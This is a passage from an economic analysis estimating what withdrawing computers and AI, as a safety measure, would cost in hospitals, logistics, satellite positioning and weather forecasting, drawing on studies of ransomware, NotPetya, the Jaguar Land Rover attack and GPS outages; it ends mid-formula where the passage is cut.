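The main study of deaths is *Hacked to Pieces?* by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026). They built a database of ransomware attacks on hospitals and linked it to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. An earlier version, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, lists 74 attacks on 163 hospitals. The number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks.

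To measure deaths, the economists looked at patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began. Neither these patients nor their doctors could have known that the computers were about to fail, so the attack did not affect who was admitted. But people in hospital on a given day are sicker than average, because those with minor problems go home quickly. The economists therefore compared them with patients who had arrived in the previous five weeks and left before the attack, and subtracted the same gap at hospitals that were not under attack:

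effect = (deaths among patients present − deaths among earlier patients) at attacked hospitals − (the same difference) at comparison hospitals

Neprash and colleagues measured the share of patients who died in the hospital and compared attacked hospitals with two other groups. Relative to similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state, the attack raised the death rate by 1.27 percentage points on a base of 3.74%, an increase of 34%. Relative to hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later, it raised the rate by 1.40 points on a base of 3.64%, or 38%. The later victims presumably had the same weaknesses that attract criminals, so those weaknesses are unlikely to explain the increase.

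The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The standard error in the first comparison implies a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 2.1 points, or an increase of 11% to 57%. The same comparison in the earlier version gave a rise of only 0.77 points, or 21%. McGlave and colleagues also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Either that measure was too noisy to show a difference, or some patients who died during the attacks would have died within weeks anyway.

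Other results in the earlier version support a causal link. In the 31 attacks where the press reported diverted ambulances or delayed care, deaths rose by 36–55%, more than in the full sample. Revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week, the largest drop of any service. The hospitals had as many clinical staff as before, but the staff could no longer see the information they needed.

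The attacked hospitals also had help that would not exist in a rollback. Nearby hospitals took in almost all the emergency patients that the attacked hospitals turned away, and Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already admitted to the nearby hospitals. Such help is less useful when it is farther away. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024) reports that the nearest unattacked hospital was four to seven times farther from rural hospitals than from urban ones.

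Emergency patients may suffer even when a working hospital is nearby. In May 2021, ransomware disabled a group of four hospitals in San Diego for a month. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) found that visits to two nearby emergency departments rose from 6,114 before the attack to 7,039 in the attack and recovery phase, with more ambulance arrivals and longer waits. In *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*, Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024) studied people whose hearts had stopped before they reached these two hospitals. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack, and afterwards returned to about 40%.

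Those percentages represent 4 of 10 patients before the attack, 1 of 22 during it and 5 of 12 afterwards. With numbers this small, the true rate could have been anywhere from 12% to 74% before the attack and from almost zero to 23% during it. Pham and colleagues also lacked complete data on ambulance journey times and on whether bystanders had attempted resuscitation. The drop is probably real, because it is large and reversed when the attack ended, but the estimate is too imprecise to extrapolate to a whole country. It doesn't contradict the finding on neighbouring hospitals by Neprash and colleagues, whose patients were already in hospital, whereas a person in cardiac arrest can die because an ambulance drives a few minutes farther.

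The earlier WannaCry ransomware attack did much less damage in England. It infected 34 hospital trusts in May 2017. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that admissions at those trusts fell by about 6%, with no difference in deaths in emergency departments. This is only weak reassurance, because a researcher stopped the software from spreading on the first day, and an average trust recorded only about one emergency-department death every three days, so a moderate increase would have been hard to detect. The study also did not count deaths on the wards, where the American economists found their effect.

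On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers worldwide, whereas ransomware normally hits one hospital group at a time. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. The researchers were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses to detect cyberattacks, so they could see which services stopped responding. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Most hospital services came back within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days.

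Tully and colleagues did not measure what happened to patients, but their study shows that a single mistake can affect a third of hospitals at once, which would leave far fewer neighbouring hospitals able to help. The outage was too short to be a good guide to a permanent loss of computers.

Ireland in 2021 probably came closest to a level 4 rollback, because the public health service disconnected its entire network while it dealt with a cyberattack. But private clinics still had their computers, and those clinics were very important to cancer patients during and after the attack.

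### What electronic records added

The adoption studies find a much smaller effect. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients* (Bogale, Derseh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 54 studies. Of the 32 on electronic health records, which different providers can share, 9 found lower mortality, 21 found no clear effect and 2 found higher mortality. (The abstract gives these counts as 8, 22 and 2.) Of the other 22, on records kept within one organisation, 14 found lower mortality and none found higher.

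Bogale and colleagues pooled the 42 studies with suitable data and found an odds ratio for death of 0.95 (95% interval 0.93 to 0.97). The odds of death are the number of patients who die divided by the number who survive, so when few patients die, a ratio of 0.95 means about 5% fewer deaths. Going back to paper would then raise deaths by about 5% (1/0.95), compared with 34–38% in the ransomware study.

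Both figures can be right because a ransomware attack can take away more than electronic records added. A hospital that introduced electronic records usually already had computerised laboratory machines and scanners, and it kept them. Ransomware can disable the records, the laboratory system, the images and the telephones at once. Staff at the attacked hospitals also had little practice with paper. *Electronic Health Records and Quality of Care* (Yanamadala, Morrison and colleagues, 2016) studied patients in six US states, and by 2011 only 3.5% of them went to hospitals with no electronic records. Many of today's doctors and nurses have never worked without them.

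One of the two unfavourable studies suggests that changing systems can itself be dangerous. When a children's hospital introduced computerised ordering, the odds of death among children transferred there for specialist care more than tripled over the next five months. The other study tested alerts for kidney injury within electronic records, so it provides little evidence on whether paper is safer.

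A figure of 5% may also be too low for a withdrawal today, because benefits tend to grow as staff learn a system and hospitals add functions to it. In one study in the review, mortality was 18–19% lower after two to three years. Many of the other studies measured outcomes soon after adoption. For example, *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals* (Lee, Kuo and Goodwin, 2013) followed 708 hospitals for only two years after adoption and found that 30-day mortality fell by 0.182%. But few of the studies in the review were randomised trials, and hospitals that buy good software may also be improving in other ways. I would not put much weight on any single figure, but the long-run effect of losing records alone is very probably well below a third.

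### An upper bound on the deaths

The ransomware result gives a rough ceiling on what the loss of hospital records could cost in lives. Suppose that every American hospital stayed permanently in the condition of an attacked hospital in its first week:

cost = hospital deaths per year × proportional rise × value of a statistical life

About 700,000 people die as hospital patients in the United States each year, and GDP is about $30 trillion. A 35% rise would mean 245,000 more deaths a year. Valued at $10 million each, those deaths would equal $2.45 trillion, or 8.2% of GDP. That is more than the country spends on hospital care, which McGlave and colleagues put at nearly 7% of GDP. The 95% interval for the rise, 11–57%, corresponds to 2.6–13% of GDP.

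The 35% rise applies only to patients who were already in the hospital when the computers failed. A few weeks into a rollback, every patient would have arrived after the failure. For patients admitted during the first week of an attack, McGlave and colleagues found a smaller rise of 13–15%, but hospitals were diverting ambulances at the time and may have kept the easier cases.

| Assumption | Rise in deaths | Extra deaths a year | Value | Share of GDP |
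|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients present when an attack began | 35% | 245,000 | $2.45 trillion | 8.2% |
| Patients admitted in the first week | 14% | 98,000 | $0.98 trillion | 3.3% |
| Reversal of the average gain from electronic records | 5% | 35,000 | $0.35 trillion | 1.2% |

The long-run figure for records should lie towards the bottom of the table, because hospitals would adapt. Adapting would also cost money: if using paper raised hospitals' running costs by 10%, for instance, that would add about 0.7% of GDP. The value of a statistical life may also overstate the loss, since it is based on the choices of ordinary adults, and many hospital patients are old and very ill. Counting years of life instead of lives would give a smaller sum.

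Imaging could shift the total in the other direction. Ransomware often disconnects scanners from the network without disabling them. When a 2020 attack forced one hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's referral network offline, its radiologists kept working on paper. The death rates in the ransomware study therefore reflect delayed and missing images more than a complete loss of scanning, and unaffected hospitals nearby could still scan urgent cases.

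A complete loss of computers would make strokes harder to treat. Some strokes come from a clot and others from bleeding, and the symptoms can look the same. A drug that dissolves clots can save a patient who has one but kill a patient who is bleeding, so doctors rely on a scan to tell them apart. Without a scan, they would have to withhold the drug from nearly everyone or give it without knowing the cause. Surgeons would also open more abdomens to find out what was wrong. Neither the ransomware studies nor the adoption studies estimate how many patients would die as a result, but each 1% rise in hospital deaths would mean 7,000 more deaths, a loss valued at $70 billion or 0.23% of GDP. Exempting scanners from the rollback would therefore be justified even if it saved relatively few patients.

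### Losing medical AI

A level 2 rollback would keep records and scanners but remove the AI that helps doctors use them. Some of the strongest evidence of what patients would lose comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening with AI support. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the trial's first analysis, which covered 80,033 women. With AI, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

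Later results were stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 people screened and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. In the trial's 2026 results, there were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI. These cancers appear between screenings and are often ones that screening missed. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was designed only to show that AI was no worse.

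If Sweden withdrew the software, radiologists would go back to reading each image twice. Their reading work would rise by about 79%, because with the software it is only 56% of what double reading requires, and they would find about 140 fewer cancers at screening for every 100,000 women. Doctors would discover many of those cancers later, and the trial has not shown how many women would die as a result. The loss would be much smaller than the loss of CT, and more radiologists could make up part of it.

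This loss would also be fairly easy to avoid. A program that reads breast X-rays is far smaller than a leading language model and can run on modest hardware, and the MIRI draft already exempts medical AI. General-purpose models are harder to exempt, because the chips that run them can also run the systems that a level 2 rule is meant to stop. As doctors come to depend on those models, withdrawing them will do more harm.

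## Logistics and supply chains without computers

Hospitals get their drugs, gloves and spare parts through the same ports and warehouses that supply shops and factories. Ships and lorries can move without a computer network, but logistics workers rely on one to know what is in each container and where it should go next. Cyberattacks show that suddenly losing this information is very expensive. Doing without the network permanently would probably cost much less per year, because firms could hire clerks and keep more goods in stock.

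### One container from order to shelf

Suppose a shoe factory in Vietnam sends a container to a chain of shops in Ohio. The factory's agent books space on a ship through the shipping line's website, and software produces the bill of lading, the document that entitles its holder to collect the goods. Agents used to book by telephone or telex, and clerks typed the bill and posted it to the buyer. Going back would require many more clerks and a working telephone or telex network. Most telex networks have closed, and modern telephone exchanges are computers, so a level 4 rollback that didn't exempt them would prevent agents from booking by telephone too.

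The ship then crosses the Pacific using satellite positioning. Earlier navigators used radar, the stars and Loran, a network of radio masts on land that the United States has since switched off. Ships still carry compasses and radar, so crews could manage with some retraining and wider safety margins.

Before the ship reaches Los Angeles, the importer files an electronic customs declaration, and software helps officers choose which containers to inspect. Brokers once brought paper declarations to the customs house. At today's volumes, returning to paper would require more brokers and officers, and containers would wait longer in port.

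The port itself is harder to run by hand. Software plans the order of unloading and records where each container stands in the yard, since a crane may have to move several others to reach one at the bottom of a stack. Clerks used to do this with cards and wall charts. *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019) found that American ports handling fewer than 500,000 standard 20-foot containers a year still work largely by hand. But the ten ports above that size took in 91% of the imports at the country's 15 largest container ports in 2017. Los Angeles alone received about 14,700 standard containers per working day. To run it on paper, managers would probably have to stack containers lower so workers could find and reach them, and the port would need more land or have to accept fewer ships.

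A lorry takes the shoes to a warehouse, where workers follow directions from a screen or headset to the right shelf. In older warehouses, each product had a fixed place and workers carried a printed list. Many modern ones put goods wherever there is space and record the location only in a database. Their owners would have to count everything and rearrange the building before anyone could work from a list. Highly automated warehouses would need rebuilding.

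When a customer buys an item, the till subtracts it from the shop's stock and the system orders a replacement. Before supermarkets began scanning barcodes in 1974, staff counted the shelves and sent in an order, perhaps once a week. Manual counting and ordering would be the easiest step to restore, but shops would learn about changes in demand several days later and need larger stocks to cover the delay.

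Each of these steps can be done by hand, unlike a CT scan. The difficulty is the volume of work, and recent experience of handling it on paper comes from companies that had to switch overnight.

### NotPetya

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, a program that scrambled the data on the computers it infected. It entered through an accounting program that Ukrainian companies used to file taxes, but spread beyond Ukraine through the networks of multinational firms. One of these firms was Maersk, a Danish company with 76 port terminals and about 800 ships. Its fleet made up nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity.

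*NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) describes how seventeen of Maersk's terminals stopped. Crane operators could not load or unload, lorry drivers queued outside, and staff had to find temporary power for refrigerated containers before the contents spoiled. Customers could no longer book shipments, which cut off Maersk's main source of shipping revenue. After several days, employees at the affected ports began keeping records on paper and taking orders through WhatsApp and Gmail.

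Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but NotPetya also wiped about 150 machines that controlled access to the network. These machines had no backups except one another. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the office there during the attack. An employee carried the data to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew with it to Britain. The company then rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, with up to 600 people at the recovery centre at a time. Full recovery took nearly two months.

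Maersk reported that its volume fell by only 20% and put the cost at $250–300 million, though some staff suspected it was higher. Most of its terminals had not stopped, however, and the improvised booking system ran on other companies' computers. In a level 4 rollback there would be no WhatsApp and no undamaged copy to fetch from Ghana. The 80% of normal volume that Maersk still moved is therefore better read as an upper limit on what a shipping line could carry in the first weeks of such a rollback.

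NotPetya also reduced profits at its victims' customers. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identifies eight large listed companies that the attack hit directly, including Maersk, the drug maker Merck and the delivery company FedEx, whose European subsidiary was still using manual processes six weeks later. The paper compares the change in profits at 233 of these companies' customers with the change at firms of similar size in the same industry and country. The customers' annual profits before interest and tax fell by 1.3% of assets relative to the comparison firms, about a quarter of the typical firm's profit.

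Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' total losses at $7.3 billion, which they call a conservative estimate. That is four times the $1.8 billion that the eight companies reported losing. The factor of four is rough, because the standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 2.5% of assets for the fall in customers' profits. Some of the lost business may also have gone to competitors, in which case the economy as a whole lost less than the customers did. But the sample leaves out smaller firms that are not listed on a stock exchange, so it may miss some losses.

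The losses were concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers. Customers lost profits if they had one to four suppliers in the same industry as the company that was hit, but not if they had five or more. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant harm to suppliers of the companies that were hit, or to the customers' own customers. Affected firms also borrowed more from their banks, which let them maintain investment and employment.

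In a rollback, all five suppliers and the bank would lose their computers in the same week. The fourfold figure is therefore a poor guide to the size of a general failure and is probably too low, although the same study suggests that losses fade after one step along the supply chain when the rest of the economy is working normally.

### Jaguar Land Rover

A factory can stop when its computer systems are down, even if its machines are intact. In late August 2025 hackers broke into the network of Jaguar Land Rover, one of Britain's largest manufacturers, and the company shut down its systems as a precaution. Its main British plants made no cars for about five weeks. *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a New York Times report that links Russian hackers to the attack. Outside experts suspect that the Russian state at least tacitly approved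 it, but nobody has established this.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that rates the severity of cyber events, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organisations. During the halt, JLR lost production of close to 5,000 vehicles a week in Britain. The Centre valued this at £108 million a week in fixed costs and lost profit, excluding losses at overseas plants, suppliers and dealers. JLR has nearly 1,000 direct suppliers and thousands more behind them. Some suppliers cut pay or laid off staff, and at least one owner took out a personally guaranteed loan to keep the business going.

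This estimate dates from October 2025, before anyone knew how long the recovery would take. The Centre assumed that output would rise in a straight line from 8 October and reach its normal level in early January. According to JLR's *Annual Report 2026* (2026), it was back to normal by mid-November. The difference can be expressed in weeks of lost production:

- with the assumed recovery, 5 + 12.7/2 = 11.4 weeks
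- with the actual recovery, 5 + 5.4/2 = 7.7 weeks

If the whole cost were proportional to lost production, it would fall by about a third, to £1.3 billion. Some of it, such as rebuilding the network, doesn't depend on production, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher, but £1.9 billion now looks too high.

JLR (2026) reported that annual profit before tax and exceptional items fell from £2.5 billion to £14 million, but how much of that fall was due to the cyberattack is unclear from the accounts, because American tariffs, weak sales in China and the planned end of older Jaguar models also contributed.

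The effect on the British economy was small. The Office for National Statistics recorded a 28.6% fall in vehicle production in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off GDP that month and 0.06 points over the three months to September. Services grew slightly that month. The damage was severe in one sector and hard to detect in the others, as it was when German industry lost Russian gas.

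The attack is weaker evidence about whether people can build cars without computers, because JLR expected to get its systems back and had good reason to wait. Restarting too early could have let the hackers in again. The order of repairs does suggest that JLR most missed its computers for tasks that mainly involve keeping records. It announced in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) that it had increased its capacity to process invoices, so that it could pay suppliers, and that its parts warehouse was returning to full operation.

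### Losing satellite positioning

Governments have commissioned estimates of what would happen if satellite positioning networks failed. The best known of these networks is the American Global Positioning System (GPS). Each satellite broadcasts the time, and a receiver works out its position from the small differences in when the signals arrive. Many industries also use the signals as a very accurate clock.

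O'Connor and colleagues at the research institute RTI interviewed nearly 200 experts and estimated that a GPS outage would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, or just under 2% of daily GDP in 2017. They assumed the outage would last 30 days and that the Russian, European and Chinese systems would fail too. An outage in April and May could cost up to 50% more, because American farmers use GPS to steer their planting machinery. C4ISRNET (2019) gives the study's totals for the month as up to $35 billion, or $45 billion in the planting season.

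About $10 billion of this would fall on maritime industries, according to ExecutiveGov (2019), but between $2.5 billion and $4.2 billion of that loss comes from recreational boating. O'Connor and colleagues valued the days that people would no longer spend on the water and assumed that nobody would make up for them later. The loss of enjoyment is real, but it does not affect freight, so the maritime total overstates the loss to shipping.

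The British study estimates a much larger loss from a shorter outage. *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (Flytkjær and Sabri, 2023) puts the loss at £1.4 billion for one day and £7.6 billion for seven. GNSS, or global navigation satellite systems, is the general term for GPS and its equivalents. The seven-day loss equals about 18% of a week's GDP. Nearly half of it, £3.5 billion, comes from slower ambulances, police and fire engines, and another £1.7 billion comes from road traffic, mostly drivers' lost time. Much of this harm would not show up in GDP, which is one reason the British and American estimates differ so much.

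Ports account for £1.3 billion of the British total. Flytkjær and Sabri assume that automated cranes stop within minutes and that other cargo handling loses 70% of its efficiency. Factories then run short of parts, slow down after four hours on the first day and send workers home. Car makers, which the model treats as entirely dependent on containers, lose 80% of their output for the week.

These assumptions seem pessimistic. Most factories hold more than four hours' worth of parts, and a car plant that loses a week's production can recover some of it through overtime. The study mentions overtime as an extra cost, but its loss for car makers, 1.5% of annual output, is 80% of one week's production and assumes none is recovered. The figures could be too low in other ways. The 2017 edition, London Economics' *Economic impact to the UK of a disruption to GNSS*, treats the outage as a standalone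 event and warns of possible optimism bias.

The British study estimates both the cost of a sudden failure of satellite positioning and the technology's annual benefit compared with a world that had never developed it and relied on other methods. The study is therefore most useful for comparing evidence from outages with evidence from adoption.

| Use | Annual benefit | Loss in a 7-day outage | Loss as a multiple of one week's benefit |
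|---|---|---|---|
| All uses | £13,622m | £7,644m | 29 |
| Emergency services | £5,805m | £3,534m | 32 |
| Road transport | £5,674m | £1,660m | 15 |
| Shipping, excluding ports | £451m | £183m | 21 |
| Surveying | £128m | £527m | 215 |
| Finance | £1.7m | none | 0 |

A week without satellite navigation signals would cost surveyors four times as much as they gain from them in a year. They could work with older instruments, but only if they still had them. Finance would lose nothing, because exchanges and trading firms already keep accurate clocks of their own. For the whole economy, extrapolating the one-week loss to a year would give a figure 29 times the annual benefit. If the signals were withdrawn permanently, the annual cost would fall towards the annual benefit as people bought maps and manufacturers resumed making older equipment.

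O'Connor and colleagues found a similar contrast at sea. They estimated that the maritime sector gained close to nothing from GPS between 1984 and 2017, because Loran and other methods would have done the same job, but an outage now would be costly because Loran is gone. Rebuilding this kind of fallback is cheap. The RNT Foundation's *$1.32B/day Damage w/o GNSS* (2017) quotes London Economics' estimate that a British system with three masts would cost about £50 million over 15 years. The Foundation campaigns for such systems, but even at ten times that estimate, the system would cost less than half as much as a single day's outage.

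A rollback might not need to touch satellite positioning. The satellites only broadcast, and the chip in a basic receiver is far too weak to train or run a dangerous model. A sensible rule would exempt both, which would let ships, ambulances and farmers keep one of their most valuable digital services. The case for this exemption is at least as strong as the case for exempting medical scanners.

### The lasting cost of slower information

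After a few years, firms would have replaced lost software with clerks, telephones and larger stocks. Stocks help firms keep selling when supply falls. In the last three months of 2025, JLR supplied 43% fewer vehicles to dealers than a year earlier, but sales to customers fell by only 25% (JLR, 2026). Dealers received 59,200 vehicles and sold 79,600, so about 20,000 buyers got a car that was already in the supply chain when production stopped.

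A standard formula from inventory management shows how much more stock slower information requires. If a shop counts its stock every R days and a delivery takes L days to arrive after each order, then on average

stock in days of sales = R/2 + L + k × √(R + L)

R/2 is the stock that builds up with each delivery and sells before the next. L is the stock already on its way. The last term is a reserve against unexpectedly high demand, and it grows the longer the shop has to wait before it can react. For a product whose daily sales vary by about as much as their average, k = 2 is reasonable if the shop wants to run out only rarely.

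With computers, the shop might count daily and receive goods in three days, so R = 1 and L = 3, and it would need 0.5 + 3 + 4 = 7.5 days of stock. If it counted weekly and paper orders took six days, it would need 3.5 + 6 + 7.2 = 16.7 days, about nine more. Ten extra days is therefore a plausible round figure, though the increase would be smaller for goods with steady demand and larger for those that cross several borders.

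American manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers had combined sales of about $1.9 trillion a month in 2025, according to the Census Bureau, or $62.5 billion a day. Logistics textbooks commonly put the cost of holding stock at 20–30% of its value a year, which covers storage, insurance, goods that go out of date and the return that the money could have earned elsewhere. Taking the middle of that range:

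- extra stock = 10 × $62.5 billion = $625 billion
- annual cost = 25% × $625 billion = $156 billion
- share of GDP = $156 billion / $30 trillion = 0.5%

At 20% the cost would be 0.4% of GDP, and at 30% it would be 0.6%. The sales figure includes the same shoes each time a company sells them on, which is appropriate here because each company would hold extra stock. Using sales overstates the cost slightly, because sales include a profit margin that the value of stock does not.

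Even if firms needed 30 extra days of stock, the annual cost would be only about 1.6% of GDP. But they would have to build up the stock first. Ten days' worth equals 2% of a year's GDP, and producing that much more than customers buy would be very hard while factories and ports were disrupted. In an emergency rollback, firms would have to start with the stock they already had.

A sudden stop would cost far more. Manufacturing, wholesale, retail and transport make up roughly a quarter of US GDP. Flytkjær and Sabri assume a 70% loss of efficiency for most port cargo. If output in these four sectors fell by the same share, one month would cost 25% × 70% × 1/12, or about 1.5% of annual GDP. That is as much as holding the ten extra days of stock would cost over nearly three years, and it excludes failures that spread to other sectors. Firms might make up some of the lost production later, as JLR's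 suppliers could, but only once they had a working system again.

The stock calculation omits the cost of extra clerks. A million more workers at $60,000 each would add $60 billion a year, or 0.2% of GDP, but nobody has estimated how many the country would need. The calculation also doesn't work for fresh food, because shops cannot keep ten more days of stock that spoils quickly. Flytkjær and Sabri follow strawberries from a Spanish field on Monday to a London supermarket on Thursday. Britain imports about £22.7 billion of fresh food a year. If slower paperwork spoiled another tenth of it, the loss would be £2.3 billion, or around 0.1% of GDP, and shops might stop selling some fresh food out of season.

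Other goods would disappear because they sell too slowly. Shops that count stock by hand have reason to carry fewer sizes and brands, and manufacturers that cannot track small orders have reason to make fewer models. People would still have shoes, but they might have to wait for their size or settle for a different pair. Little of that loss would show up in GDP, and neither the evidence from the cyberattacks nor the satellite studies include an estimate of its cost.

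## Weather forecasting and environmental monitoring without computers

Weather forecasting would be harder to do without computers than record-keeping in ports and warehouses, because it depends on so much calculation. In the 1910s the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson worked out a six-hour forecast for a patch of Europe by hand. It took him about six weeks, and the answer was badly wrong. He later guessed that 64,000 people calculating by hand could just keep up with the world's weather. Without computers, forecasters would go back to drawing pressure maps and judging from experience where storms would move, which worked for a day or two ahead.

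### How a forecast is made

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives about 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million available to its forecasting system, according to ECMWF's *From space to forecast* (2026). Most come from some 90 satellite instruments. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys supply the rest and help correct errors in the satellite readings. Satellites detect radiation rather than air temperature itself, and a computer works out temperature and humidity from the wavelengths that different gases absorb and emit.

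The next step is data assimilation, which combines the new observations with a short forecast from the previous run. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the method in outline. For a single temperature, it amounts to a weighted average:

best estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

K, the weight given to the observation, is the forecast's error variance divided by the sum of the forecast's and the observation's error variances. If the forecast was 20°C, a thermometer shows 22°C and both are equally reliable, K is 1/2 and the best estimate is 21°C. If the thermometer's typical error is twice the forecast's, K is 1/5 and the best estimate is 20.4°C. ECMWF solves a version of this problem for the whole atmosphere at once.

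A supercomputer then divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them over the next few minutes. It repeats this until it has covered ten days or more. Halving the width of the cells quadruples their number. It also doubles the number of time steps, because air crosses a smaller cell sooner. The computing needed therefore grows with the cube of the resolution. ECMWF's cells are about 9 km wide. With a thousandth of the computing, it could run the same forecast only with cells about 90 km wide, too wide to show the core of a hurricane.

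Weather forecasting needs observations as well as fast computers. In spring 2020 the pandemic grounded most airliners, which normally report wind and temperature as they fly. ECMWF had calculated a year earlier that losing all aircraft reports would make short-range forecasts of wind and temperature at cruising height up to 15% worse. Some aircraft kept flying, so the actual loss of accuracy was presumably smaller. Satellites supply far more data than aircraft do, especially over the oceans, where few other observations could replace theirs.

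### Going back to the computing of the 1980s

By a common rule of thumb, the useful range of weather forecasts has grown by about one day per decade. Iowa Public Radio (2023) describes forecasts as relatively accurate up to ten days ahead. Going back four decades would then shorten that range by four days, so six-day forecasts would be about as accurate as ten-day forecasts are now. Forecasters who can now see a storm coming a week ahead would see it three days ahead.

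Computing accounts for only part of that gain. Since the 1980s, space agencies have launched better satellites and scientists have learned to represent clouds and oceans more accurately. Forecasters would keep this knowledge after a rollback, although slow computers could not process most of the satellite data. If half of the gain came from computing, a rollback would lose two days of it.

Hardly any rollback would leave forecasters without computers. ECMWF's mid-1980s supercomputer performed a few hundred million calculations a second. An ordinary laptop is about a thousand times faster, closer to the speed of the centre's late-1990s machines. The table gives rough estimates for each level of rollback, assuming no exemptions.

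| Level | What forecasters lose | Fallback | Warning time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing they use today | – | None |
| 2 | AI weather models | Physics-based models on supercomputers | Up to a day for tropical storms |
| 3 | Supercomputers | Physics-based models on office computers | Up to three days |
| 4 | Rapid exchange of observations, including satellite data | Local readings, maps and experience | Nearly everything beyond a day or two |

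Exemptions could prevent most of the loss at levels 3 and 4, as they could for medical scanners. The world has only a few dozen major forecasting centres, and governments run nearly all of them, so inspectors could check that nobody was using their supercomputers to train large AI models. Weather services exchanged observations over dedicated lines long before the internet, and could do so again.

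### Losing only the AI models

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, rather than solving the physical equations. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that AIFS has been fully operational since 25 February 2025. It runs alongside ECMWF's physics-based model.

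*AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (Lee, 2026), a Korean review, collects the main results in favour of AI. Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat ECMWF's physics-based model on more than 90% of 1,380 measures, and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip. AIFS was up to 20% better at predicting the tracks of tropical storms. The American weather agency's AI model uses 0.3% as much computing as its physics-based model.

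If the error in a storm's predicted position grows in proportion to the forecast's lead time, a 20% smaller error makes an AI forecast for five days ahead as accurate as a physics-based forecast for four. Withdrawing the AI models would then shorten the warning by up to a day, and by less for storms on which AI has a smaller advantage.

Physics-based models did better in other comparisons. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compares ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting points. The physics-based ensemble was substantially better at every forecast range, though statistical corrections for each ensemble's usual errors narrowed the gap. Lee also describes a 2026 study in which ECMWF's physics-based model consistently beat three AI models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

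These results conflict partly because researchers measure different things. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), an international comparison of weather models, points out that developers trained many early AI models to minimise the average squared error. This rewards a model for leaving out small features it cannot place exactly, because a sharp storm in the wrong position counts as two errors, one where it was forecast and one where it struck. The resulting forecasts are too smooth and make tropical storms too weak. The AI models also leave out some quantities that weather services need. Several centres now use an AI model to guide the large-scale pattern and a physics-based model to fill in the detail, and a level 2 rollback would end that combination too.

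AI models have also relied on supercomputers to run the data assimilation that supplies their starting point. That may change. In November 2026 ECMWF described running a system in real time that makes forecasts directly from observations. A month later it introduced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead, described in its *AIFS-SUBS* (2026). Withdrawing AI from forecasting would do modest harm now, but the harm is likely to grow. It would be greatest for poor countries that cannot afford a supercomputer but could run an AI model on a single chip.

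Like medical software, AI weather models would be easy to exempt. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 of its own AI chips, which could have performed at most about 2 × 10^22 FLOP in that time. This is a fiftieth of the limit at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a training run, but enough to require the inspectors' approval.

### What forecasts are worth

Forecasts are free, so economists cannot infer their value from a price. In *Fatal Errors*, Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) measured that value in lives. They matched all recorded deaths in the mainland United States from 2005 to 2017 with the official temperature forecast issued for each county a day earlier. They compared days with similar actual temperatures but different forecast errors. Forecasters already use everything they know, so the remaining error is close to random.

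When the forecast average was above 30°C, each degree that the forecast was too low raised deaths by 0.073 per 100,000 people over six days, about 3% of the average daily rate. Forecasts that were too high had no clear effect. In freezing weather the pattern reversed, and forecasts that were too warm raised deaths. People act on forecasts. When the forecast for a hot day was one degree higher, Americans spent 40 minutes less on leisure and more time on work and chores.

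Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving the typical error would save 2,243 lives a year. Their model makes deaths from forecast errors proportional to the square of the typical error, so halving it removes three-quarters of those deaths. The total must therefore be about 2,990. The same rule gives a rough estimate of what worse forecasts would cost:

extra deaths = 2,990 × (m² − 1)

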